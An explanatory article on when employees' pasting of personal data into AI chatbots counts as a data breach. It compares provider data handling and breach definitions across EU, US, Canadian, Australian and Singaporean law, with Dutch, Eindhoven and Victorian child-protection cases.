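# When sending data to a model provider counts as a privacy breach

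## What happens to a prompt after it is sent

When an insurance clerk pastes a client's claim file into a chatbot and asks for a summary, a copy of the file goes to another company. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on computers controlled by a model provider, the company that operates the AI model. The prompt is the text the clerk sends, together with any attached files. What the provider does with the prompt afterwards depends on the kind of account, its settings and sometimes the contents of the file.

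Privacy laws limit whom an office may pass its clients' details to, and many also require it to report data breaches. Regulators have called some cases of entering such details into a chatbot breaches. The Dutch privacy regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, published *Caution* (2024) after several reports of breaches in which employees had shared patients' or customers' data with a chatbot. In one case, according to DutchNews' *Dutch privacy watchdog warns firms that use AI chatbots* (2024), a family doctor's assistant entered patients' details into a ChatGPT-based program, and they ended up on the tech company's servers.

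### The path of the text

*AI Privacy Risks & Mitigations* (2025) traces a prompt from the user's screen through the provider's interface to the model and back. An outside expert wrote it for the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators. In this general description, the prompt is logged along the way and may be reused for training, but the details differ between services.

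The clerk's browser sends the file over an encrypted connection. Encryption prevents anyone who intercepts the file from reading it, but the provider's systems must decrypt the text before a model can process it. Subcontractors can also be involved in decryption. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, uses the network company Cloudflare for some requests from customers' own software, so that decryption happens inside a chosen region.

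Software then splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the model calculates a reply from them using its weights, the numbers set by earlier training. Answering doesn't change the weights, so a stranger who asks the model about the client a minute later gets nothing from the claim file the clerk pasted. OpenAI may keep the intermediate results of the calculation, in encrypted form, for up to 24 hours, which avoids repeating the work if the same text is sent again.

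Many chatbots now also search the web or operate other programs for the user, which may pass part of the prompt to other companies. The EDPB expert describes an assistant that books a trip and sends the traveller's preferences to an airline's system and the dates to a hotel's. OpenAI warns customers that data passed to outside services is subject to those services' own storage rules. Anthropic (2026), the company behind Claude, added details about such sharing to its consumer privacy policy in July because Claude increasingly carries out long tasks with third-party apps.

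After replying, the provider usually has the text in more than one place. It keeps the chat history so that the clerk can come back to the conversation, and it keeps logs that help engineers trace errors and help the provider catch abuse. Storage after the answer has gone out is called retention, and deleting the chat does not end it immediately. OpenAI removes deleted consumer chats from its systems within 30 days, with exceptions for security and legal reasons and for chats it has already separated from the account. A year of the clerk's logged prompts could also reveal a good deal about the insurer, not just individual clients, a risk that the EDPB expert lists under data aggregation.

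Providers also automatically filter what goes into the model, what comes out, or both, to block harmful requests or strip out sensitive material. A filter may be a short script or a second language model. Many are classifiers, programs that sort text into categories such as "probably a threat". The result is new data about the prompt, and OpenAI may store it in its abuse logs with the text. The result can also affect how long a provider keeps a chat. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* gives a two-year limit for keeping chats that the company's systems flag as violating its usage policy, far longer than it keeps an ordinary chat after deletion. A claim file describing an assault might conceivably trip such a filter, even though the clerk who sent it did nothing the filter is meant to catch.

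People may read the prompt as well. OpenAI says its staff or contractors may view a consumer's content to investigate abuse or a security incident, to give support, to handle legal matters and, unless the user has opted out, to improve its models. Google tells users of its Gemini apps that human reviewers, some from outside firms, see some of their data, and asks users not to enter confidential information they would not want a reviewer to see. The chat window does not show users whether anyone has read their prompts.

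The provider may also use the conversation for training, in which case it does help to adjust a later model's weights. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* explains that the company may train on conversations from consumer accounts unless the user opts out, and that it first takes steps to reduce the personal information in them. A model can memorise pieces of its training text, so a detail from the claim file could in principle reappear in an answer to somebody else.

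These events are not equally likely. Transmission and processing happen every time, and storage of some kind nearly every time. Humans read some prompts. Training depends on the account and its settings, and reappearance requires training and is unlikely even then. Reappearance tends to attract the most worry, but a privacy regulator can object before it happens. The Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner (OVIC), which oversees privacy in the public sector of the Australian state of Victoria, treats entering the data as a problem in itself. In *Use of publicly available Generative AI tools in the Victorian public sector* (2026), OVIC notes that some tools let users switch off both recording and training, but that its concerns about disclosure and unauthorised access remain even then.

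### Consumer service, business service, API

The clerk can reach the same model in several ways, and the provider's obligations change with each.

A consumer service is an account, free or paid, on the provider's standard public terms. Anthropic, for example, counts its paid Pro and Max plans as consumer products along with its free plan. An employee can open such an account in a minute without the employer knowing, and the employer then has no contract with the provider.

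With a business service, the employer buys the accounts and signs a contract that limits what the provider may do with the data. OpenAI does not by default train on content from its business, education and healthcare workspaces. Google publishes a separate privacy guide for organisations that use Gemini through its Workspace office software, and the guide also covers the ordinary Gemini website. Two employees could therefore use the same web page under different rules, because one has logged in with a work account and the other with a private one.

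Direct access uses an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. The clerk presses a "summarise" button in the insurer's claims software, which sends the file to the model, and may never see the provider's name. OpenAI has not trained on API data since March 2023 unless the customer opts in, but by default it keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days. Approved customers can have their content left out of those logs. If an outside firm wrote the claims software, the file also passes through that firm's servers, and the firm may keep its own logs. According to the EDPB expert, whoever builds the connection is responsible for securing it.

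It is safest to assume that an account's exact terms matter more than its label. API access does not always come with business terms. Google has offered free access to Gemini through an API, and the April 2025 version of its *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* allowed human reviewers to read what came through the unpaid tier and told users not to submit personal information to it. Providers may also keep data under business terms. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* sets the same two-year limit for flagged chats as the consumer rules do.

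### Whose data, and who decides

Much of the discussion, including outside Europe, uses terms from European law. The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Some other laws use the term "personal information" for much the same thing. Removing the client's name from the claim file before pasting it may not be enough if the date of the accident, the street and the injury together point to one person. The privacy commissioner of British Columbia likewise cautions in OIPC's *About generative AI tools* that details someone could combine with other information to identify a person also count as personal information.

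The GDPR also distinguishes between controllers, which decide why and how to use personal data, and processors, which handle the data on a controller's behalf. The insurer is the controller of its claim files, and a firm it hires to store them is a processor. Both have legal duties, but the processor may not use the files for its own purposes.

A model provider can be a controller or a processor. According to the EDPB expert, a provider that only generates answers on the customer's instructions is a processor, and one that keeps the prompts for its own purposes, such as improving its models, also becomes a controller. The expert doubts that the processor role fits easily where the provider owns the model, and suggests that the provider and its customer may sometimes be joint controllers. Providers draw the line roughly by type of account. Under an archived version of Anthropic's *Privacy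 Policy* (2025), the company acts as controller for people who use Claude for themselves, and as processor when it handles personal data on behalf of commercial customers. Under the GDPR, however, the controller is whoever in fact determines the purposes and means of processing, whatever the contract says, so the provider's role must be assessed separately for each use of the data.

The roles explain why one and the same paste can be routine or unlawful. In the European Union's definitions a processor is not a "third party". An insurer that sends claim files to its processor under a proper contract is outsourcing work, as it does when it hires a payroll firm. If the clerk sends the file through a private account, the provider receives it as an outsider with purposes of its own, and the insurer needs a legal ground for handing it over, which it very probably lacks. (Somebody who pastes a friend's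 letter at home, for purely personal reasons, is outside the GDPR altogether. The clerk is at work and is not.)

### Breach and violation

Under the GDPR, a personal data breach is a security failure that leads to the loss, destruction or alteration of personal data, or to unauthorised disclosure or access. This is narrower than the everyday term "privacy breach", which covers any misuse of personal data. Here, "privacy violation" means any unlawful handling of personal data, whether or not security failed.

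Much unlawful handling of data is not a breach. The German lawyer Thomas Helbing writes in *Personal Data Breach (Data Breach)* that processing without a legal basis is unlawful but does not in itself amount to a breach. If the insurer adopts a chatbot for all its claims and never tells its clients, it may well be violating their rights, but there has been no security failure. If the chatbot's summary gets the client's diagnosis wrong and the clerk files it, the duty to keep data accurate applies even without a security breach, according to staff guidance from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO).

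A breach can also occur without a violation, though this is less common. EDPB's *Personal data breaches* (2025) gives the example of a burglar who steals a USB key holding an encrypted backup. The organisation must record the theft as a breach, but it has not necessarily infringed the law. Pasted prompts often involve both, because a clerk who sends a client's file to an outsider against the rules has usually caused both a security failure and an unlawful disclosure.

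Hard cases depend on what "unauthorised" means. The ICO's *Personal data breaches* counts it as a breach when someone passes data on "without proper authorisation", and includes deliberate acts by the organisation itself. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens asks whether the chatbot company gains access that it should not have. Both descriptions fit the clerk with the private account, but not a clerk using a business service that the insurer has approved and contracted for. The case is less clear when a manager tells the whole team to use the free version, because the team then has permission of a sort. On Helbing's approach that could be only unlawful processing, while the ICO's phrase "proper authorisation" leaves room to call it a breach.

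In the EU and the UK, an organisation must record every breach, notify the regulator within 72 hours if a risk to people is likely, and tell those people if the risk is high. These duties don't apply to other unlawful handling of data, though a regulator may still act on it.

An office that discovers the clerk's paste must therefore first ask whether the disclosure was authorised, which it can mostly answer from its own records of the account, contract and policy. It must then ask what the provider did with the file. The terms and settings show only what the provider was entitled to do, and the office may be unable to find out what it actually did. OpenAI logs all staff access to user content, but it holds those logs itself, and the EDPB expert warns that customers of closed models, which outsiders cannot inspect, have to rely on the provider's safeguards. A processor that suffers a breach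 must inform the controller, but this rule does not apply to a provider acting as a controller in its own right, so the insurer might never hear of a leak from the clerk's private account.

Last, the office must decide whether to report. OVIC expects Victorian agencies to notify it whenever personal information has gone into a public tool. Under the GDPR, the decision depends on the likely risk to the client, and the 72-hour deadline runs from when the office becomes aware of the breach, probably well before the provider has answered any questions. The ICO accepts an incomplete first notice as long as the rest follows without undue further delay.

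## How different laws define a breach

Whether the insurer has had a breach depends partly on where it does business. Nearly all breach laws require access or disclosure that was "unauthorised" or "not permitted". They differ on whether a security measure must have failed, and on whether what matters is permission from the employer or permission under the law. The clerk's paste is hard to classify on both points, because the clerk had every right to open the claim file and deliberately sent it to a company that may protect it better than the insurer does.

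### The European definition

Article 4(12) of the GDPR defines a personal data breach as "a breach of security leading to" one of several harmful results, so both must be present. For a pasted prompt, the result is usually disclosure, which is fairly easy to show. Lawyers can disagree about whether there was a breach of security, because the GDPR doesn't define that term.

The main official reading is in the EDPB's *Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR* (2023). The guidelines describe a confidentiality breach as an unauthorised or accidental disclosure of, or access to, personal data. An integrity breach alters the data, and an availability breach destroys them or cuts off access. If pasting a claim file is a breach at all, it would be a confidentiality breach. The guidelines also count data as lost when they still exist but the controller has lost control over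 them, such as when a device with a customer database on it goes missing or ransomware encrypts the only copy. The insurer still has its claim file, so "disclosure" fits the paste better than "loss" does, although nobody at the insurer controls the copy on the provider's servers.

The EDPB writes that unauthorised or unlawful processing may include disclosure to recipients "who are not authorised to receive" the data. This supports calling the paste a breach, since the insurer never authorised the provider to receive anything. But the same sentence also covers "any other form of processing which violates the GDPR". Taken literally, that would make a faulty privacy notice a data breach, which the EDPB can hardly mean. The phrase "unauthorised or unlawful processing" comes from the GDPR's general security principle in Article 5 and does not appear in Article 4(12), and in the next paragraph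 the EDPB describes a breach as a type of security incident. It adds in a footnote that such an incident needs no outside attacker and can come from an organisation's own processing.

### Health data in the United States

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996, or HIPAA, covers American health insurers, most healthcare providers and their vendors, so it would apply to the clerk at a health insurer but not at a car insurer. Under eCFR's *§ 164.402 Definitions*, a breach occurs when someone obtains, sees, uses or passes on a person's protected health information "in a manner not permitted" by the privacy rules, and this compromises the information's security or privacy. The definition does not include the phrase "breach of security". According to the regulatory history in Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Regulations*, the definition clarified that "unauthorized" in the underlying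 statute means not permitted by HIPAA's Privacy Rule. A disclosure the rule forbids is therefore unauthorized even if a manager approved it.

An unpermitted disclosure counts as a breach unless the organisation can show a low probability that it compromised the information. The organisation must consider at least how sensitive and identifiable the information is, who received it, whether anyone actually acquired or viewed it, and how far the organisation has reduced the risk. A hospital could argue that a large model provider with strict internal controls is a low-risk recipient. It would have more difficulty showing that nobody acquired the information, because the text is on the provider's servers.

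The exceptions don't help much. One covers staff who unintentionally see or use information in good faith and within their authority, and another covers accidental disclosures between authorised colleagues. Neither covers deliberately pasting information into an outside company's service. The closest exception applies when the hospital believes in good faith that the recipient could not reasonably have retained the information. A hospital might rely on it for a service that stores nothing, but not for an ordinary chatbot that keeps the conversation in the user's history.

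The hospital can make the same disclosure lawful by signing a business associate agreement, the contract under which a vendor handles patient data on its behalf. In July 2013 Oregon Health & Science University reported a breach to the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) because it had stored patient data with an internet service provider without such an agreement, according to HHS's *Resolution Agreement* with the university. The provider was Google, and The National Law Review reported that the university had put more than 3,000 people's data in Google Drive and Google Mail and settled for $2.7 million. The settlement also followed the theft of unencrypted laptops and a thumb drive, so it's unclear how much the university would have paid for the cloud storage alone.

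HHS's guidance on cloud services treats storing patient data without a business associate agreement as a violation, however well the cloud company protects the data. The cloud company has HIPAA duties even if it hasn't signed an agreement. If it didn't know that it held patient data, it has a defence if it corrects the problem within 30 days of when it knew or should have known. HHS wrote this guidance for organisations that use a cloud company, and it is less clear whether a model provider takes on these duties when a nurse opens a private account.

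### State, national and Victorian rules

American state laws reach well beyond healthcare, and many use the phrase "unauthorized acquisition". California's covers the unauthorised acquisition of computerised data that compromises the security, confidentiality or integrity of personal information. A provider that stores the clerk's chat has acquired the data in any ordinary sense. The insurer's lawyers would more likely argue over "compromises", or over the exception for employees and agents who acquire data in good faith for the business's own purposes. A provider looks like an agent if it has a contract with the insurer, but not if the insurer has never dealt with it. California also defines personal information much more narrowly than Europe does, mostly as a name together with something like a social security number, a driver's licence number or medical information. New York's law is broader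 in one respect, because it also counts unauthorised access.

PIPEDA, Canada's federal privacy law for private companies, defines a "breach of security safeguards" as the loss of, or unauthorised access to or disclosure of, personal information that results from a breach of an organisation's safeguards "or from a failure to establish those safeguards". An incident can therefore count as a breach even if the company had no safeguard for an employee to break.

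Australia's national scheme, part of the Privacy Act 1988, covers unauthorised access, unauthorised disclosure and loss, whether or not security failed. It applies only where a reasonable person would conclude that serious harm to somebody is likely. Other laws consider the level of risk in their rules on reporting, but Australia makes it part of the definition. Sending a file to a model provider could therefore be an "eligible data breach" if the file describes someone's psychiatric illness, but might not be one if it describes a dented bumper.

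Victoria has its own law for its public bodies, and OVIC judges chatbot use against that law's Information Privacy Principles without first asking whether there was a breach. Principle 2.1 limits use and disclosure, and principle 4.1 requires security. OVIC considers that entering personal information into a publicly available tool will likely contravene the principles, and it gives invented examples. In one, a hiring manager enters five candidates' CVs, interview notes and references, and trainers at the overseas company read them to improve the model. OVIC finds a disclosure that contravenes both principles. In another, an employee enters a prisoner's details to draft a parole report, and OVIC finds an unauthorised disclosure although the scenario has no human reader at the company. In a third, a teacher enters notes on a pupil, and OVIC lists the security principle and the one on transfers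 out of Victoria, but not the disclosure principle. This looks more like loose drafting than a deliberate distinction, because the three tools receive the text in much the same way.

Singapore has one of the widest definitions, which does not require a security measure to have failed. Its statute, as reproduced in LawPlayer's *Personal Data Protection Act 2012 s 26A*, covers "unauthorised access, collection, use, disclosure, copying, modification or disposal" of personal data, and the loss of a device where any of these is likely to follow. The country's regulator, the Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC), uses the same list in its *Guide on Managing and Notifying Data Breaches under the PDPA* (2021).

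| Law | Events that count | Must security have failed? | Does "use" count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR (EU) | Destruction, loss, alteration, unauthorised disclosure or access | Yes | Not listed |
| HIPAA (US health data) | Acquisition, access, use or disclosure that the rules do not permit | No, but the event must compromise security or privacy | Yes |
| California | Unauthorised acquisition of computerised data | No, but the event must compromise security, confidentiality or integrity | Not listed |
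| PIPEDA (Canada) | Loss, unauthorised access or disclosure | Yes, or the organisation never set up safeguards | Not listed |
| Privacy Act (Australia) | Unauthorised access or disclosure, or loss, with serious harm likely | No | Not listed |
| Personal Data Protection Act (Singapore) | Unauthorised access, collection, use, disclosure, copying, modification or disposal, or loss of a device | No | Yes |

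### An easy case from Singapore

Singapore's first reported AI-related breach would probably have counted under most of these definitions. *Bee Cheng Hiang exposes customer e-mail addresses due to bad AI prompt* (Chee, 2026) reports that an employee of a food company asked a generative AI tool to write a program for a mass marketing e-mail, but did not tell it to hide the recipients' addresses from one another. On 25 April the program sent the message in batches of 1,000, and everyone in a batch could see all the addresses in it. The breach affected more than 95,000 customers. The employee had tested the program by checking activity logs, but had not looked at the test e-mail.

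The unauthorised recipients in this case were other customers, who were clearly not the company's processors and were never meant to receive the list. According to the PDPC, the addresses did not pass through any AI-powered process, and the cause was human error, not a fault in the tool. The case is "AI-related" only because the faulty code was written with an AI tool. It also sets little precedent, because the PDPC accepted a voluntary undertaking from the company on 2 September instead of issuing a formal decision. The company's promises included an independent technical review of AI-written code that involves personal data.

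### A deliberate paste to a secure company

It is harder to decide whether a breach has occurred when an employee enters personal data into a chatbot run by a reputable AI company. For the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the answer depends on the employer's rules. It considers it a data breach when employees do this on their own initiative and against their agreements with the employer. When chatbot use is part of the organisation's policy, it sees no breach, but adds that the use is often unlawful anyway. A legal analysis published by Officiële Bekendmakingen, the Dutch government's official publication service, also concludes that state employees who enter personal data into generative AI will in most cases have no legal basis for it.

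The first argument for calling the paste a breach is that the insurer never authorised the provider to receive the claim file. This matches the EDPB's wording, and the GDPR has no exception for recipients with good security. In one EDPB example, an outsider accidentally receives a customer's data and tells the company about it. The EDPB regards this as clear evidence of a confidentiality breach, even though the outsider is honest and the data may go no further. The insurer has also lost control of the data, because it can no longer decide who reads the provider's copy or when to delete it. The EDPB lists loss of control over personal data among the harms a breach can do to people.

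Anyone who takes this view still has to find a breach of security. They usually look to the employer's own rules, because the GDPR counts organisational measures as security along with technical ones. Article 32, on security, requires an employer to take steps to ensure that staff handle personal data only on its instructions. A ban on private chatbot accounts is one such step, and the clerk broke it.

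The opposing argument is that Article 4(12) describes a breach of security that leads to a disclosure, so the two should be separate events. If every unauthorised disclosure proved its own security failure, the opening words of the definition would be redundant. The clerk had legitimate access to the file, the connection was encrypted, and no intruder got into the provider's systems. On this view, the insurer has disclosed data without a legal ground, through an employee doing ordinary work for it, and should answer for that under the rules on lawful processing. The EDPB's description of a breach as a type of security incident supports this view. Its phrase about any processing that violates the GDPR does too, because it is so broad that it could make every violation a breach, and a reading with that result is probably wrong.

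Sending the data looks more like a breach when the employer has forbidden the tool, because a specific measure failed before the data left. Alston & Bird, a law firm that analysed the Dutch warning, is slightly more cautious and writes that using a chatbot against company policy "could be sufficient" for a breach. If the employer has approved the tool, it is hard to identify a measure that failed, and unlawful processing is the better description.

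The Dutch warning doesn't cover an employer that has no rule at all. Canada's definition does, because it expressly includes a failure to establish safeguards. Article 4(12) of the GDPR has no such wording, so a European employer could argue that there was no security measure to breach. But the employer would then be admitting that it lacked security measures, which the EDPB treats as a separate infringement from failing to notify a breach. Regulators can penalise both.

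The Dutch line also has an uncomfortable result. An insurer that bans chatbots must treat one clerk's disobedience as a breach, while an insurer whose policy is to run all its claims through a free chatbot has no breach, even though far more of its clients' files end up on the provider's servers. Breach rules give those clients no right to hear about it. HIPAA avoids this because its test is what the rules permit, not what managers allowed. In Singapore the answer depends on what "unauthorised" means, and the definition doesn't settle whose authority is needed.

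### What a contract with the provider changes

Under a business service, the provider still receives the file, but the insurer has authorised it to do so. Article 28 of the GDPR requires a binding contract for this. The contract must, among other things, set out the purpose and duration of the work, restrict the provider to the insurer's documented instructions, and require it to delete or return the data at the end. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens suggests that organisations could also arrange for the chatbot provider not to store what staff enter, and Alston & Bird recommends terms that restrict storage and use.

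The insurer's contract with a model provider covers only the accounts opened under it, not a clerk's private account with the same provider. The contract doesn't give the insurer a legal ground for its own use of the file, and it doesn't authorise staff to use the file however they like. If a clerk uses the approved chatbot to summarise a neighbour's claim out of curiosity, the provider is an authorised recipient, but the clerk's access is unauthorised.

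The contract also determines what the model provider may do with the data. In the United States, HHS's *Sample Business Associate Agreement Provisions* (2013) lets the parties choose whether the vendor may use patient data for its own management and administration. The parties should also specify whether the vendor may remove identifying details from the data, and what it may do with the data afterwards. Two hospitals that use the same model could therefore have authorised different uses of their data.

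If the provider trains a model on the claim files when its contract does not allow it, Article 28(10) of the GDPR makes it a controller for that training, so it needs its own legal ground and will have trouble finding one. Whether it has also caused a breach is less certain. It already held the files, and training does not by itself show them to anyone new. Article 4(12) does not list "use", so the insurer would have to rely on the EDPB's broad phrase about processing that violates the GDPR. If the provider's staff read files that the contract closed to them, the argument for a breach is simpler, because that is unauthorised access. Under HIPAA, an unpermitted use is presumptively a breach in either situation, and the vendor is directly liable.

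How a law defines a breach affects what a vendor must report to its customer. HHS's sample agreement requires the vendor to report any use or disclosure it becomes aware of that the contract doesn't allow, whether or not it is a breach. Under the GDPR, a processor must report a breach to the controller without first assessing the risk, and if one incident affects many customers, it must report to each of them. But a provider that classes its unauthorised training as a violation and not a breach may conclude that this duty doesn't apply. A European customer can address this by copying the wider American reporting clause into its contract.

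## Staff who paste personal data into public chatbots

A reporting clause binds only a provider that the insurer has hired, and the clerk's private account comes with no such contract. Regulators have most plainly called this situation a breach, but mostly in warnings or by accepting what organisations reported about themselves, so nobody has properly tested the arguments against calling it one. In Australia, however, OVIC's *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker* ended with formal findings and a binding order against a government department.

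### The Dutch warning

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens described one other incident in its August 2024 warning, besides the case of the family doctor's assistant. An employee of a telecommunications company had entered a file that included customers' addresses into a chatbot. The regulator named neither organisation and announced no penalty.

It called sharing the medical data "a major violation of the privacy of the people involved" and noted that the law gives such data extra protection. It made no similar comment about the addresses, but listed both incidents as data breaches. On this approach, the sensitivity of the data affects how serious a breach is, not whether one has occurred.

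The regulator explains that a data breach involves access to personal data without permission or without intent. The employee meant to send the text, so the case depends on permission, which the company behind the chatbot did not have. The regulator adds that employees often don't realise the company keeps what they enter. The regulator did not ask for proof that anyone at the company had opened the file. An office that e-mails a client's file to the wrong firm is in much the same position, since it seldom learns whether anyone read the attachment.

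However, the regulator said this in a press release, not a decision. The organisations had themselves reported these incidents as breaches, so the regulator had no opposing argument to answer. A lawyer could still argue that no security measure failed, but few employers will want to try. The regulator says that when staff leak personal data in this way, the organisation must in many cases notify both the regulator and the people affected. According to *Dutch DPA warns employers of AI data breaches*, a commentary by the law firm Pinsent Masons, failing to notify can lead to enforcement, including fines. Reporting something that turns out not to be a breach has much milder consequences.

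In February 2025 the regulator said, more tentatively, that entering information about other people into DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, could break privacy law, according to Dutch News' *Dutch privacy watchdog warns about uploading info to DeepSeek* (2025). Its chairman, Aleid Wolfsen, cited serious concerns about how the company handles users' data. That warning was about one company's practices, whereas the 2024 warning did not depend on the provider's reputation. The regulator's 2024 examples of the assistants people use at work were ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot.

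The regulator recorded dozens of breaches from the use of chatbots at work in 2025, a sharp increase according to Rankiteo's *Dutch privacy watchdog warns of rising AI chatbot data leaks*. These were still a tiny share of all reported breaches. The regulator received 39,407 breach reports that year and counted 1,742 account takeovers, according to Hart van Nederland's *Privacywaakhond waarschuwt* (2026).

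The true number of chatbot cases is almost certainly much higher than the few dozen the regulator hears of each year. *Helft van de werknemers gebruikt privé AI-accounts voor werk* (Schouten, 2026) describes a national survey in which 49% of Dutch employees said they used a private AI account for work at least sometimes. Much of that use will involve no personal data, but most employers are probably missing the cases that do or not reporting them.

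### Eindhoven

On 23 October 2025 the Dutch municipality of Eindhoven reported that its staff had uploaded 2,368 files to public AI tools over 30 days. The files included personal data about residents and municipal employees, according to Rankiteo. The municipality called the incident a "datalek" (data breach) in the headline on its news page.

The number of files is a poor guide to the number of people affected, because one spreadsheet can list a whole neighbourhood while another file may contain nothing personal. The count also covers only thirty days, and staff had presumably been uploading files before then. Michelle Westhoeve of the law firm Ploum attributes the uploads to ignorance and convenience, not malice, and describes the scope of the leak as unclear (*AI in the Workplace*, 2026).

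Eindhoven had worked to improve its handling of privacy in the years before its AI leak. The regulator placed the municipality under intensified supervision in March 2023, partly because it reported breaches late or not at all. PONT Data&Privacy's *Intensified surveillance at Eindhoven municipality terminated* (2025) lists other failings, including missing risk assessments and personal data kept past its deadline. The municipality then wrote a privacy policy, introduced a procedure for data breaches and raised its score in an outside assessment from 2.1 to 3.6. The regulator ended the supervision on 13 October 2025, ten days before Eindhoven reported the leak.

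The improvements did not keep staff away from public chatbots, but they may still have had some effect. The municipality had previously failed to report breaches, and this time it reported one that it might easily have overlooked. An organisation with weaker procedures could have had the same uploads and no breach on record.

In February 2026, NL Times reported criticism of an Eindhoven professor who had sent student data to OpenAI through software the professor had built. Such a tool would normally use OpenAI's API, which has better terms than the public chatbot for how OpenAI holds the data, but the professor would still need the school's permission to send it.

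### The child protection report

Around September 2023, a child protection worker at Victoria's Department of Families, Fairness and Housing used ChatGPT to help write a report for the Children's Court. The report was about a young child whose parents faced charges relating to sexual offences, though not against the child. Such reports describe the risks to a child and the parents' ability to provide care, and the court uses them to decide whether the child needs protection. The worker's team manager approved the report.

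About a week later, on the day of a hearing, one of the department's legal staff read the report and noticed strange language and a poor risk assessment. The report recorded that the father had used the child's doll for sexual purposes, but elsewhere listed the same doll among the "age-appropriate toys" that showed the parents' care. The department withdrew the report, submitted a new one, told the people affected and, in December 2023, notified OVIC. The errors did not change any decision about the child.

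The worker admitted using ChatGPT but denied entering personal data, claiming to have removed names and identifying details first. Neither the department nor the regulator could see what the worker had typed, so OVIC decided what was more likely than not. Names and other personal details appeared often in the passages that showed signs of ChatGPT. The worker had wanted to save time, which made it less likely that they had removed every identifying detail and then put them all back. Anyone that careful would probably also have noticed what the report said about the doll. Information from the team also suggested that the worker had entered clients' names when showing colleagues how to use ChatGPT. OVIC concluded that the worker had entered names and other information about the mother, the father, a carer and the child.

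All of this evidence is circumstantial, but it suggests that the worker entered personal data, and the team's evidence is hard to explain if the worker was telling the truth. The department's secretary, Peta McCannon, accepted that the department had contravened the law but insisted that nobody could definitively confirm that the worker had entered personal data.

OVIC's conclusion that the data had been disclosed followed easily from that finding. OVIC reasons that when someone enters personal data into the free version of ChatGPT, the data go to OpenAI and the public body no longer controls them. OpenAI can decide to train its models on the data or pass them to others. The regulator did not look for evidence that OpenAI had done either. On its reasoning, the disclosure was complete once the worker sent the prompt. It also writes that OpenAI has "ownership" of the information, which is an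 odd claim, since storing information does not make a company its owner. The argument doesn't need that claim, because it depends on who controls what happens to the data next.

OVIC also counted the disclosure as harmful in itself. The mother, the father and the carer variously described feeling anxious and overwhelmed when they learned of it. As far as anyone knew, nobody had misused their information, but they could not be sure it would not be misused later.

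### What the department did wrong

OVIC found that the department had contravened two of Victoria's privacy principles because it had no controls aimed at the risks of ChatGPT. Principle 3.1 requires reasonable steps to keep personal data accurate, and principle 4.1 requires reasonable steps to protect them. OVIC judged the contraventions serious, given the nature of the information and the effect of the incident. It noted that the incident might also have contravened other principles, including the limits on disclosure and on sending data out of the state, but it did not test those, so it made no finding that the worker's disclosure itself broke the law.

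The security finding would probably have stood even if the worker had told the truth about the names, because the department had done just as little to prevent such a disclosure. But the failure would have been harder to call serious.

The department argued that it had controls, citing its acceptable use policy, online courses on privacy and security, a code of conduct and three sessions for managers in May 2023. It also pointed out that the worker had broken several provisions of the policy. OVIC thought it unreasonable to expect staff to work out from general material whether and how they could use a new kind of tool. The department had no rules covering these tools and no technical measures restricting access to them.

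Dutch and Victorian law differ, but together the two regulators' positions work against an employer that relies on an old computer-use policy. Under the Dutch approach, a clerk's violation of the policy may be enough to make the paste a breach, yet having the policy may not be enough to show the Victorian regulator that the employer took reasonable care.

The department reviewed 796 cases that the worker's unit had handled in a 12-month period and found signs in 100 of them that staff might have used ChatGPT. OVIC examined documents from nine of those 100 cases and concluded that staff had probably entered personal data for some of them as well. Across the department, nearly 900 employees, almost 13% of the workforce, had visited the ChatGPT website in the second half of 2023. The department maintained that the court report was an isolated incident.

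### The order and the later guidance

The department issued specific guidance on 25 October 2023, before OVIC considered an order but probably too late for the worker who wrote the court report. The guidance told staff to assume that anything they entered into a public AI tool could become public, and not to enter client or case information. OVIC found the content broadly adequate, although the guidance also asked employees to do their own risk assessments, which weakened the prohibitions. But OVIC decided that the risks in child protection were too great to manage by policy alone.

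The compliance notice of 3 September 2024 gave the department until later that month to tell child protection staff not to use generative AI text tools such as ChatGPT in their work. From 5 November 2024 to 5 November 2026, the department had to block 15 named services, scan for similar new ones and prevent staff from using Microsoft 365 Copilot. It also had to report to OVIC four times over the two years on how well this worked. The notice imposed no fine, but failing to comply with it is an offence.

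The blocking list includes Grammarly and QuillBot, writing aids that staff may not think of as chatbots but that also receive whatever text the user wants improved. It leaves out AI features built into common search engines, so the block alone would not have stopped a worker from typing a family's details into them. The block also applied only to child protection staff, although many other parts of the department handle sensitive information.

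The regulator let the department ask for changes before the two years were up if the technology or the department's own controls improved, but it wanted to see the highest standard of verifiable evidence first.

For everyone else in the Victorian public sector, the regulator relies on guidance. OVIC expects organisations to report any entry of personal data into a public tool, regardless of the level of harm, and expects the same for other government information that is not already public or approved for release. This expectation may be older than the June 2026 edition, because OVIC describes that month's revision only as a clarification about using AI in decisions. The first version, from February 2024, covered only ChatGPT, and the March 2025 version extended the guidance to all public tools.

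Under the guidance, staff should also be trained on which tools they may use and what they may enter, training the department lacked in 2023. The guidance doesn't cover everything a Dutch doctor's practice would have to worry about, because Victoria regulates health information under a separate law, the Health Records Act 2001.

### The same pattern elsewhere

Denmark's data protection authority, Datatilsynet, is receiving more reports from public employees about sharing citizens' data with services such as ChatGPT. B.T.'s *Tilsyn ser flere sager om deling af personoplysninger med AI* (2026) reported this on 2 December, drawing on records that the broadcaster TV 2 had obtained. Like the Dutch figures, these are notifications, not decisions by the regulator. The increase could mean that more staff are pasting data, that more employers are noticing, or that more people know to report it, and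 all three are likely.

In these cases, employees doing ordinary work, such as writing a report or handling a customer file, used a public tool that their employer had not approved for that purpose. As far as the regulators describe them, no contract between the employer and the provider covered the data. No outsider broke into any system, and nobody showed that a person at the provider had read the files or that a stranger had obtained them. The New South Wales case, in which a contractor uploaded a spreadsheet to ChatGPT, is similar.

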